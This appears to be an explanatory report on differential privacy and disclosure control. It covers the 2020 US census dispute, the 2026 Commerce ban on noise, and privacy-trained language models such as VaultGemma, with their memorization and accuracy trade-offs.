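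Disclosure control made census data on tribal areas less accurate and less detailed. TopDown treats each state's tribal areas as a separate branch of the hierarchy, which improves accuracy for these areas as a group, but individual reservations don't get noisy counts of their own. The Bureau also set minimum populations below which it would not publish detailed tables. *New 2020 Census rules make it harder to navigate Native American data*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, estimates that about 80 percent of the tribal groups that used to receive a full set of statistics would no longer get ages broken down by sex. Differential privacy also greatly reduced the accuracy of figures for the smaller tribal areas.

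In New Mexico, only the Navajo Nation was due to receive the full tables, with almost two dozen age categories for each sex, according to News4JAX's *Tribal nations face less accurate, more limited 2020 census data* (2023). Sixteen of the state's 22 populated tribal areas were likely to get four age groups, and two pueblos no age breakdown. The census had already missed an estimated 5.6 percent of the American Indian and Alaska Native residents of reservations. Even if the noise is small compared with the undercount, these residents bear a large share of both.

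### A language model trained privately from the start

In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google describe a model with 1 billion weights that they trained under differential privacy from the first update. It was the largest open-weight model of this kind at its release. They trained it on the same data as the ordinary Gemma 2 models, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, because the noise added for differential privacy distorts an update less when it is averaged over more examples. Training made about four passes through the data and ran on 2,048 specialized chips.

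The whole run has an epsilon of at most 2, with a negligible delta. If someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a certain sequence was in the training data, the finished model can raise that estimate to about 7 percent at most. But this guarantee covers one sequence at a time, and the developers included some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a passage in one of those documents, epsilon could be as high as 14, which guarantees almost nothing.

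The table compares VaultGemma with a recent ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2 from 2019. The first two tests are multiple choice, and the third requires the model to supply the answer.

| Percentage correct | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E: easy school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: choosing the sensible ending for a passage | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
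| TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older design and training recipe rather than from privacy. The pattern still matches the theory, which predicts that clipping and noise hide rare facts first. VaultGemma was only three points behind Gemma 3 on SIQA, a test about everyday social situations, and the gap was widest on TriviaQA, whose answers are often facts that appear in relatively few documents.

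The developers checked for memorization by running the standard 50-token test on about a million training passages. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, either exactly or with up to 10 percent of the text changed, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some. This result suggests that VaultGemma's true rate on this test is probably below about three in a million. In the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2, however, the standard test found less than a quarter of what a broader search could extract.

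### More false statements

A model that has failed to learn a fact might leave it out or produce a false one. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training leads to more false statements. They started with GPT-J, an ordinary model with 6 billion weights whose training data ended in 2020, and trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI topics, most of them too new for GPT-J to know, and 231 newer articles on science. They then gave the model a title and had it write the article. FactScore, an automated measure, splits each generated article into single claims, checks them against the real article, and gives the percentage it supports.

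| Version of GPT-J | New AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before the further training | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Trained further without protection | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Trained further with an epsilon of 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Trained further with an epsilon of 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI topics, the share of claims that failed the check rose from 62.3 percent without protection to 66.2 percent at epsilon 16 and 68.4 percent at epsilon 8. The first row shows that private training mostly erased the improvement the new articles would have brought, leaving the model about as unreliable as before. The model did worse than the original only on the AI topics at epsilon 8, by 1.3 points, which Ramesh and colleagues say could be chance. The difference between epsilon 16 and no protection on those topics was also not statistically significant, but the other differences from the unprotected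 model were.

Five graduate students checked a sample of the texts by hand. Even in the better texts, they judged that the source article supported 54 percent of the unprotected model's claims and 32 percent of the private model's. They often disagreed with FactScore about individual claims, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

Ramesh and colleagues also looked for the cause. After private training, GPT-J spread the probability of the next token over more candidates than after ordinary training, so a wrong name or date was more likely to appear. Private training made no significant difference on subjects that GPT-J had already learned before 2020. A developer who takes a capable model trained in the ordinary way and trains it privately on a hospital's records would therefore probably not reduce its accuracy on subjects it had already learned, but the model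 might learn little from the records.

VaultGemma did worse, since it had no earlier knowledge to draw on. Its FactScore on the AI topics was 43.2 percent, compared with 51.9 for Gemma 3. On the science topics it scored 39.5 percent, about the same as the largest GPT-2, although VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles, which were written after GPT-2's release.

Another experiment measured how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it. Ramesh and colleagues invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without protection, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at an epsilon of 13 or below the model didn't learn even the facts that appeared that often. These thresholds probably don't apply to large training runs. The experiment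 had only five facts at each frequency, and VaultGemma, which was trained with an epsilon of 2 and half a million examples in each update, evidently learned some general knowledge. None of the experiments trained the private models to express uncertainty, which might have replaced some of the false statements with admissions of ignorance.

### Rare facts, smaller groups and other languages

Protecting census tables and models hides small contributions, so accuracy falls for statistics about few people, such as those for a town of 800, and for facts found in few documents, such as one that appears on two web pages. The town's residents also gain privacy from the noise that makes their statistics worse, but a user who gets a false answer from a protected model is usually not one of the people whose text is protected.

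Protecting either census tables or models can reduce accuracy for small groups. Several earlier studies of text and image classifiers found that private training reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples. It is less clear whether this applies to models that write text. Matzken, Eger and Habernal (2023), in *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on free books and found that doing so privately had almost no effect on gender bias. One of their tests scored how often the model preferred a man in sentences about jobs, with 50 as neutral. The original GPT-2 scored 43.7, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 59.1, and private fine-tuning left it at 43.6, possibly because it changed the model very little. Men and women are also both common in the data, so the study does not test what happens to a minority.

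Accuracy should also fall in languages with little text on the web, for the same reason it falls on rare facts. The published evaluations of VaultGemma do not measure this, because its training data and the benchmarks were mainly English.

### Cheaper measures

Most developers use methods that reduce accuracy less but offer weaker guarantees. Removing duplicates from the training data is the easiest of these to defend. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that a common collection of web text contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Models trained after duplicates and near duplicates were removed produced memorized text about a tenth as often, and reached the same or better accuracy with less training. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred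 once.

Deduplication has almost no effect on accuracy, but it only reduces repetition. A passage that occurs once stays in the data, as does a phone number that appears on thirty otherwise different pages. Partial copies can also survive, and Liu and colleagues showed in their retraining experiment that these are often enough for a model to complete a passage.

Developers can also change the training loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce. In 2024 Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues proposed the "goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens, for example one in four, out of the calculation. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, so when it generates the passage it has to guess them and soon departs from the original. The method skips the same tokens in every copy of a passage so that the model can't learn them from another copy. In a deliberately extreme test,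 they trained a Llama 2 model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model could recite 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. The effect on benchmarks was small, though the model learns from fewer tokens and so needs more text to reach the same quality. The method targets recitation, and an attacker may still be able to tell that an article was in the training data.

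Ordinary changes in training may also reduce memorization. Sinha and colleagues report that successive generations of Google's Gemma models trained without differential privacy memorized less, which they attribute to changes in design and training. They did not measure how much each change contributed, so other developers can't tell which ones to copy.

Output filters check what a model writes without changing the model. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built one in 2022 that blocked every word-for-word copy of the training data, then got around it with prompts that slightly changed the style of the text. A filter that also blocks near copies would be harder to evade but would stop more legitimate quotations, such as a clause from a statute or a software licence. If a filter blocks only text from the training data, anyone who sees it block a passage learns that the passage was in that data.

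## How statistical agencies chose their protection, and who objected

A committee of senior civil servants decided how much error the 2020 census tables would contain. The Census Bureau had been altering its published figures since 1990 with little complaint. When it announced a new method and invited comments, it received angry letters and a lawsuit, and the dispute continued after the census ended.

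### The decision to replace swapping

The Census Bureau's leaders suspected before the 2010 census that their disclosure protection was weak. Several executives said so in interviews for boyd and Sarathy's *Differential Perspectives* (2022). They had no time to build a new system, and going back to withholding tables would have revealed the weakness. They reused the methods of 2000, relying on swapping and, as boyd and Sarathy put it, on "public ignorance".

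After the 2010 count, Census Bureau executives recruited John Abowd, a Cornell economist. He had led the privacy work on OnTheMap, a 2008 Bureau tool that was the first working system to use differential privacy. His team's attack on the 2010 tables persuaded the Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee to consider differential privacy for the next census. According to the research institute Data & Society (2019), the Bureau's leaders accepted that they could not wait until 2030 to change their methods.

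The Bureau announced its plan in September 2017 and formally adopted it in December 2018. But Abowd's team did not announce its first results with names until February 2019, and its comparison with simple guessing came four years later. Users of census data therefore had to accept or oppose the change before they could see the best evidence for it. In its April 2020 report *Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census*, JASON, an outside group of scientists who advise the US government, did judge the Bureau's analysis of the weakness scientifically valid.

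### Asking users what they needed

With a limited privacy budget, the Bureau had to know which figures mattered most. In July 2018 it published a notice asking people which census tables they used and at which geographic levels. Bouk and boyd point out in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* that the notice did not mention the major change the Bureau was preparing. Abowd explained the plan on a government blog a month later.

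Users replied that they needed all the data. Hundreds signed a letter of protest, and early critics argued that the Census Bureau had no right to take the public's data away. Many seemed unaware that the Bureau had been altering the figures for almost thirty years. The Bureau's scientists had expected users to welcome the new openness and thought publishing their code would help, but most users wanted to see what would happen to the figures they worked with.

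In October 2019, about six months before census day, the Bureau released the first demonstration file, made by running the 2010 answers through a draft of the new system. That December, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on it. The co-chairs wrote in *Assessing the Use of Differential Privacy for the 2020 Census* (2020), an article for the Association of Public Data Users, that the organizers wanted to test the file on real uses and help the Bureau set the privacy budget. Speakers reported problems with small areas, small population groups and comparisons over time. According to the published proceedings, one panellist replied that such problems would hardly matter if people stopped answering the census truthfully. Dozens of participants later told boyd or Sarathy that they had left angry or distrustful.

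Critics objected for different reasons. Demographers such as Steven Ruggles doubted that the attack on the 2010 tables justified any change. Tribal organizations needed detailed figures for very small populations, and the National Congress of American Indians asked the Bureau to discuss the system in its formal consultations with tribes. Redistricting lawyers feared anything that made the official numbers look uncertain. Civil rights groups wanted accurate counts of minorities, but their members also had reason to worry about confidentiality. One of the largest, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), later defended the process, noting that the Bureau had held many public briefings before making its final decisions.

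### A budget that rose from 4.5 to 19.61

Bureau staff had always said that policymakers should choose epsilon, but there was little advice in the research literature on how to do so. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, 2018) describes how the Data Stewardship committee handled an earlier product. Its members looked at graphs of accuracy against privacy loss and picked a value of epsilon that made the data accurate enough. They then tripled that value so that researchers could publish more from the same data without asking again.

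The same committee set the budget for 2020. The U.S. Census Bureau's newsletter *New DAS Phase* describes the committee as made up solely of senior career executives, so no elected official, outside statistician or tribal representative had a vote. The next table gives the budgets for the redistricting file.

| Version | People | Housing | Total epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four demonstration releases, October 2019 to November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
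| Demonstration release, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The U.S. Census Bureau kept the privacy-loss budget low and roughly constant in the first four releases to measure how much each change to the program improved accuracy. This helped the engineers, but for eighteen months users were judging figures much noisier than the ones the Bureau meant to publish. After more than 600 test runs, the committee chose the April budget, which the Bureau revealed in a court filing a month after Alabama had sued. The Bureau wrote in *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) that it had deliberately tuned the earlier releases for privacy. Because it wrote this after the lawsuit began, the statement can't establish whether the suit led the Bureau to raise the budget.

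Comments on the April file led to a further increase in the privacy-loss budget. Users had found that figures for tribal areas had become less accurate, that errors differed between mixed and uniform neighbourhoods, and that towns and census tracts needed better counts. The committee changed the program and spent most of the extra budget on total population and on race and ethnicity for block groups and larger areas. It refused requests for nearly exact block figures because they would have made protection impossible, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021).

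The Bureau's final budget was also open to the criticism that it protected privacy too little. Even an epsilon of 10 guarantees very little privacy, and Garfinkel and his co-authors had written that the inventors of differential privacy expected values far below one. News Center Maine quoted Ruggles: "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless."

Users could measure what the noise did to their own figures, so they had specific reasons to ask for a higher budget. Nobody had comparable figures on how much each increase raised the risk of exposure. JASON's second review, *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022), concludes that the Bureau had not quantified concrete risks well enough to use them in its decisions. The test in which the final system held the attack to about the level of guessing would have been useful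 evidence in 2021, but it appeared two years later. Because users had evidence of lost accuracy and nobody had matching evidence of risk, consultation was always likely to push the budget up.

### What stayed exact and what became public

In November 2020 the Bureau announced that it would publish three kinds of count without noise: the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number of group quarters of each type (such as prisons or college dormitories) in each block. In 2010 it had also kept the total and voting-age populations of every block exact, and as late as a 2018 trial it planned to publish exact block totals. The National Congress of American Indians asked it to keep state-level figures for tribal areas exact too, but the Bureau refused, according to *Noise, Numbers, and the New Normal for U.S. Census Data*.

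The new system was much more open than the old one. For 2010, the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret even from most of its own staff. Using slides the Bureau showed its scientific advisers in 2021, boyd and Sarathy infer that the national rate was 2 to 4 percent. Garfinkel and his co-authors write that disclosure control used to have "aspects of the black arts", when a few specialists knew the methods and the agency trusted the result. For 2020, the Bureau published the privacy budget and promised to release the code that produced the final tables, since knowing how the noise works does not help anyone remove it.

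However, the Bureau at first withheld the noisy counts from before the adjustment that removes negative numbers. Cynthia Dwork and other experts in differential privacy asked for them in 2021, because outsiders needed them to separate the effect of the noise from that of the adjustment. Some lawyers objected that a second set of figures, with negative and fractional counts, would confuse the courts. Releasing the counts was also technically difficult, because the program had measured 2,016 combinations of housing type, voting age, ethnicity and race for each area. The Bureau had never meant to publish these measurements, which might reveal, for example, the racial make-up of a particular prison.

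Without the noisy counts, the experts would not vouch for the Bureau's system, though some told the court that the threat of reconstruction was real and that differential privacy was the right response. Most privacy organizations stayed silent. JASON recommended in January 2022 that the Bureau publish the noisy counts, and the Bureau released those for the 2010 test data in April 2023, long after states had started drawing their districts.

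An early decision that seemed minor made an adjustment necessary. The Bureau's other software could only read files of individual records, so the new system had to turn its noisy counts back into a list of whole people. This step caused most of the accuracy problems that users reported. According to boyd and Sarathy, the Bureau chose a higher budget than most people expected partly to limit these problems.

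### Alabama's lawsuit

Alabama, Representative Robert Aderholt and two voters sued on March 10, 2021. They argued that the Bureau would give the state deliberately distorted figures for drawing its districts, and asked the court to forbid differential privacy at any privacy-loss budget.

On June 29 three federal judges refused Alabama's request. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) explains that the law the plaintiffs sued under lets residents, members of Congress and either house of Congress bring a case, but not a state. The judges also doubted that the Bureau had caused Alabama's problem, because the state's constitution lets the legislature hold its own count if the federal census is not "full and satisfactory", an idea the state had called "silly".

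Aderholt and the voters could sue, but the Bureau had not yet released the data, so they could not show they would lose anything. Their own expert had found that the draft system tended to add people to small places, which might have helped some rural voters. The plaintiffs also complained that the Bureau had broken the rules on agency decision-making. The judges replied that the plaintiffs had waited 42 months after the 2017 announcement and 27 months after the formal adoption, too long to claim an emergency. Alabama said it had not understood the extent of the change until November 2020, when the Bureau announced which counts would stay exact.

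The plaintiffs therefore could not yet challenge the harm, and they had waited too long to get an emergency order against the decision. The judges let the claims about decision-making continue, as The Independent reported, and accepted that the voters might return to court once the data were out. Alabama's attorney general told NPR (2021) that the state would examine the August figures before deciding what to do. The plaintiffs withdrew the case on September 9, according to the American Redistricting Project. No judge had ruled on whether the law allows the Bureau to add noise to redistricting data, and a lawsuit filed in Florida in 2025 raised the issue again.

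### What the two sides took for granted

To explain why the argument became so bitter, boyd and Sarathy drew on 47 interviews, more than a dozen public events and four years of fieldwork among people involved with the census. They attributed an opinion to a group only if they had at least three examples and few or no exceptions.

Their main finding is that many users had treated the published 2010 figures as the truth. The Bureau made its demonstration files from the confidential answers as they stood before swapping. Outsiders could compare them only with the published tables, which the Bureau had swapped, so any difference combined the errors of both methods. Many did not know this or did not see why it mattered. When the Bureau explained after the 2019 workshop that the old tables contained errors too, users felt that it was attacking data it had asked them to trust for years. The Bureau's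 scientists were just as surprised that anyone had thought the tables were exact.

This account explains why the Bureau's blog posts, webinars and newsletters seemed to make people angrier. But boyd and Sarathy go too far in treating the users' trust as an illusion. Users who relied on the 2010 block totals were right that these matched the Bureau's own records. In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, a reply to boyd and Sarathy, Kenny and his co-authors stress that they set out to evaluate a change of policy. For judging how a new policy will alter district maps, the old published figures are a sensible starting point, whatever errors they contain.

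Nanayakkara and Hullman (2022), in *What's Driving Conflicts Around Differential Privacy for the U.S. Census*, studied documents and attended meetings of a task force on census quality. They argue that the sides disagreed about confidentiality as well as accuracy, including who posed the threat to it. The Bureau designed its system against outsiders who might work back from the tables to individuals' answers, but many people were more afraid of the government itself. In a Bureau survey before the census, 24 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that it would share their answers with other agencies. This fear had some historical basis, since the Bureau gave the Justice Department individual names and ages in 1918.

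Adding noise to published tables does not reduce that danger, because the Bureau still holds the exact answers. Nanayakkara and Hullman suggest that people or local bodies could add noise before the answers reach the Bureau, as Google's Chrome browser did for some of its data. Garfinkel and his co-authors had already rejected this for the census, because the noise would ruin the statistics at any sensible privacy budget.

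The sides also disagreed about what counts as proof. The Bureau's computer scientists thought the theorem that accurate statistics always leak was reason enough to act, but many users wanted to see an actual victim. Yvette Roubideaux of the National Congress of American Indians called the privacy concerns "all theoretical". Nanayakkara and Hullman think the Bureau invited this response by giving its attack on the 2010 tables so much publicity, which let critics dispute the experiment and ignore the theorem.

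Finally, they disagreed about which harms the Bureau should prevent. Kenny and colleagues showed that software could still predict a voter's race accurately from surname, address and the protected census tables, and concluded that the new system failed to keep race confidential. Ten computer scientists, including three of the inventors of differential privacy, replied that the prediction relies on facts about names and neighbourhoods and would work for someone who had never answered the census. The computer scientists are right by the test that distinguishes a real leak from Alice's guess based on the Montana figures, but that doesn't help people who don't want strangers to know their race.

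People who work with data outside the census seem to have similar doubts. For *Are Data Experts Buying into Differentially Private Synthetic Data?*, Rosenblatt, Howe and Stoyanovich (2024) interviewed 17 researchers and practitioners in fields such as economics, medicine and education about artificial records made with differential privacy. Most did not use such data and would consider it only as a last resort, and all wanted to check results against the real records. But they all saw a benefit in access to sensitive data they could not otherwise use. The interviewers recommend that researchers start with very noisy data and earn access to better versions. The sample is too small to show how common these objections are.

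### What the Bureau and its reviewers learned

In 2018 Census Bureau staff were already describing how hard it was to apply differential privacy to the decennial census. Few universities taught the method, so the Bureau had trouble hiring people who understood it, and testing needed at least a thousand times the computing power used for the 2010 census. The Bureau also usually designed many of its tables late in the decade, in consultation with users, but with a fixed privacy budget it had to know every table in advance or keep some of the budget in reserve.

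JASON's 2022 review praised the Bureau's openness but found that it had "struggled to convince stakeholders" that it had the right balance. JASON mainly advised the Bureau to stop forcing the tables to agree with one another. It said the Bureau should publish the noisy figures, including negative ones, with estimates of their uncertainty, and release as little detail as possible for single blocks, where the risk is greatest. It also recommended measuring the risk concretely, for example by testing how often an attacker could infer the race of someone who differs from most of their block. Finally, it advised the Bureau to seek clarification of or changes to Title 13's confidentiality rules, which it thought no agency could meet as currently interpreted.

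Even specialists had trouble saying what the privacy budget meant. An expert panel deleted a statement about what it implied for the odds of learning confidential information from the prepublication version of a technical appendix to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023). Khanna, McCormick and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, add in *Challenges and Opportunities for Differential Privacy in the U.S. Federal Government* (2024) that no government authority had formally approved differential privacy. They think this is the main reason other agencies have avoided it, since security officers prefer weaker techniques that are already approved.

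The U.S. Census Bureau tried to apply these lessons to the next census. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes how a working group judged ten methods, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping, against seven principles, such as openness and the ability to measure risk and accuracy. The group chose noise under a formal privacy guarantee for block populations, and the Data Stewardship committee agreed. It also decided to keep state totals exact and planned to settle everything else by the end of a 2028 rehearsal, much earlier in the cycle than before. The Bureau has since marked the page as out of date because of the Commerce Department's ban on noise.

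### Britain and Israel

The Office for National Statistics, which ran the 2021 census in England and Wales, chose a less disruptive method. It kept the swapping it had used in 2011 and added small changes to some figures in the tables. The software gives every record a fixed random number, called a key, and adds up the keys of the people in each cell of a table. The sum determines whether and by how much the software changes the count. The same group of people gets the same change in every table, so nobody can remove the error by asking for the same count repeatedly. Asghar and Kaafar defeated this kind of protection in Australia by asking for the parts of a count separately.

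Britain had no dispute like the American one, but the two countries differ in ways unrelated to the method. British parliamentary constituencies are based on the number of registered voters, so noise in the census can't affect them. The Office for National Statistics also adjusts its published census figures for people the count missed, and users know that the figures are estimates. The US Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration", and Americans expect a count rather than an estimate.

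In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published artificial records of the country's 2014 births, with an epsilon of 9.98 for the mothers and newborns. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, designed the release with people inside and outside the ministry, and report that it took flexibility on all sides. Their account of their own project is weak evidence of how satisfied users were. The file covers one year of births and was a new kind of release, so it did not replace a table that thousands of officials already used.

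The Bureau's own OnTheMap had the same advantage. Garfinkel and his co-authors write that it was a new product with privacy protection built in from the start, and that the experience did little to prepare them for the census. The experts interviewed in 2024 were also most positive about noisy data that would let them see something new. People seem to accept noise more easily in data they have never had.

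### Why the reaction was so strong

The size of the error explains the lasting complaints about tribal areas and small towns, where the noise can be large compared with the population, but not how the dispute began. Users were demanding all of the data about a year before the first demonstration file let them measure any error, and relations kept getting worse while the Bureau raised the privacy-loss budget and the errors shrank. For counts of race by block, the final system was about as accurate as swapping, which had caused no public outcry.

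Partisan stakes explain little about how the dispute began either. Data users first protested more than two years before Alabama sued, and the critics included tribes and demographers who weren't competing for districts. But politics did affect how the dispute developed. Once states needed the data for redistricting, disagreements between researchers became evidence in court, and the lawyers and experts who had worked on Alabama's case soon filed another. Some officials began to wonder whether the Bureau's openness had only given its opponents better evidence to use against it.

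There is stronger evidence that the Bureau consulted users late. It asked them what they needed without telling them why, and showed them the first protected figures ten months after it had formally adopted the system. From then on it listened to them, and it made substantial changes in June 2021. But users could influence only the system's settings, and many objected to using the system at all.

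The best-supported explanation for the objections is that the Bureau made its error visible. It had altered the tables for three decades, and many users objected only when they found out. But the Bureau stopped publishing exact block totals at the same time as it started to explain its noise, so objections to the openness are hard to separate from objections to losing the totals.

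## What followed when the US Commerce Department banned noise in 2026

On June 4, 2026, the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise from the Bureau's official statistics. The ban took effect the same day and also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes figures such as GDP. Title 13 prohibits the Census Bureau from revealing anyone's answers but lets it choose how to protect them. The order instead forbids a class of methods without setting a level of protection. Six months later, its clearest effect is a delayed survey, and most of the loss of detail that critics predicted has not yet materialized.

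### What the order forbids

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), usually called DAO 216-26, ranks three categories of method, with coarsening first for every product. Agencies may use suppression only "as a last resort", when a law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability. They may never use noise infusion, which the department defines as changing a dataset by "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". The ban has no exception for small amounts, so adding even one person as noise to the count for a county of a million would break it.

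The confidentiality laws remain in force and override the order where the two conflict. Before publishing a product, the head of each agency must review the applicable laws with the department's lawyers. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said in August that the Bureau's interpretation of Title 13 had not changed and that the law still forbids publishing anything that permits re-identification, including through reconstruction. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report Cook's statement in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, an account of a panel at the Joint Statistical Meetings, an annual conference.

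Without noise, the Bureau must either publish less detail wherever it had relied on noise or give people less protection than it has said the law requires. The department could have sought changes to the confidentiality rules, as JASON had recommended, but it left them unchanged and banned one method of meeting them.

### The department's reasons

The department made accuracy its "primary objective". If a block has three Asian residents, a table listing "one to five" is imprecise but true, while a table listing 2 is false. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), a nonprofit's analysis that takes no position on the order, counts this as a real advantage of coarsening and suppression. Readers also don't need to understand probability to understand a range.

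Cook and another Bureau official told the August panel that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain, and that the department wanted to maintain public trust. The 2020 dispute gives this argument some support, because many users lost confidence in the tables when they learned the Bureau had been altering them.

The officials also argued that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy question. The Data Foundation agrees that accountable policymakers may decide how much risk is acceptable, and it cites the American Statistical Association, which called the size of the privacy budget "both a policy and social question". A committee of career executives made that choice for the 2020 census, but voters and Congress can more easily hold a cabinet secretary responsible.

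That is a good argument for letting the secretary set the level of risk, but the order doesn't set one. Bureau officials said they would decide case by case how much risk to accept. The secretary instead decided which methods the Bureau may use, and several people in the audience objected that this is a technical matter for the agency's experts. The Data Foundation likewise treats the choice of method for a given level of risk as a statistical question, though it concedes that the law leaves the boundary unclear. A regulator of language models would face the same choice between limiting how much training text an attacker can extract and dictating how developers train.

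### The objections

The department did not ask for public comment. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls this way of overriding statistical agencies' expertise unprecedented, as far as its authors know. The Bureau had released demonstration files before using its noise system, but it had no comparable test of the ban to show users before the ban took effect. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the officials on the panel supported the department's reasons with anecdotes but no research.

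Within two weeks, five organizations of researchers and data users warned in the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the order would mean less privacy, less usable data, or both. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe. He points out that the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the figures more useful than the other methods that stopped the Bureau's own attack. His prediction is plausible for census blocks but too sweeping for official statistics in general, since the Bureau already protects most of its economic indicators by suppression.

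Coarsening is also not always more accurate than adding noise. Suppose 100 blocks each have three Asian residents. Rounding to the nearest five turns every 3 into a 5, so a city planner who adds up the blocks gets 500 instead of 300. With noise at an epsilon of 1, the errors mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of about 14. The adjustment stage of the 2020 system reduced this advantage. An agency can avoid the rounding problem for standard areas by publishing their totals directly, but the problem remains for areas with unusual boundaries, such as a flood zone or a proposed voting district.

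Some opponents of the 2020 system also dislike the ban, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Many of them had objected to noise because they needed accurate figures for small places, and coarsening and suppression can remove those figures altogether.

Other critics suspect a political motive. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports long-standing opposition to the Bureau's methods from right-wing groups, including some associated with Russell Vought, the White House budget director, and Stephen Miller, a deputy chief of staff. Bureau officials denied that the change had political aims. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the agencies what technical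 evidence they had and which experts they consulted.

### Deciding what counts as noise

The department's definition clearly covers the 2020 system, but it describes swapping poorly, because swapping exchanges households without adding random numbers. The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee of 12 people that clears data before release, nevertheless classed swapping as prohibited noise in July (North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management, 2026). Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, said this was because the research literature and the Bureau itself had long defined swapping as noise, according to the Data Foundation's *Accuracy, Access and Confidentiality*. The Bureau therefore cannot return to swapping, which it used from 1990 to 2010. The ban also covers most artificial ("synthetic") data, though staff may still use such data for purposes like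 testing code.

The ban still allowed two random methods, publishing a random sample of the records and probabilistic rounding. When counts are rounded this way to multiples of five, a 3 has a 60 percent chance of becoming 5 and a 40 percent chance of becoming 0, so the published value is correct on average. In the 100-block example, the planner's total would have a standard deviation of about 24, without the upward bias of ordinary rounding. But someone who sees a published 10 knows for certain that the true count is between 6 and 14, so the method does not satisfy differential privacy.

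The Bureau judges a random method by whether it leaves the underlying records intact. This test is strange because adding noise to a finished count also leaves the records intact, and either way chance makes the published number wrong. The Bureau has excluded probabilistic rounding from the 2030 census, and the Data Stewardship committee must approve any other use of it, product by product.

Whether noise is still legal depends more on who publishes a figure than on how risky it is. Bureau employees may use noise in a journal article if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. Tables that the Bureau published before the order stay available. Files that already contain noise can be used in new products if nobody adds more. The Bureau will also keep adding noise to employment statistics built from state records until it renegotiates its agreements with 12 states, which require noise.

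### A survey seven weeks late

The Bureau of Economic Analysis applied the order within a week, to its June 10 figures on new foreign investment. The Census Bureau had more trouble with the American Community Survey, a yearly survey that is the only source of local statistics on most of its more than 40 topics, such as education and occupation. On August 4 the Census Bureau indefinitely postponed the survey's one-year results for 2025. Two days later it said it was assessing the order's effect and looking for methods that complied, according to its *Updates* (2026). In September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, urged Lutnick to resolve the problem. The Census Bureau released the results on October 29.

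The table compares these releases with those of the previous edition, whose dates come from the Census Bureau's *2024 Data Release Schedule*.

| Survey results | Smallest areas covered | Previous edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year estimates | 65,000 people | September 11, 2025 | October 29, 2026 |
| Simplified one-year tables | 20,000 people | December 4, 2025 | October 29, 2026 |
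| Five-year estimates | Block groups | January 29, 2026 | Planned for January 2027 |

The main results came out about seven weeks later in the year than the previous edition, and the Bureau attributed the delay to the order. The simplified tables came out five weeks earlier than the year before. The population cut-offs did not change, and the Bureau did not mention dropping any tables in its announcement, so the release is not evidence that the order reduced detail.

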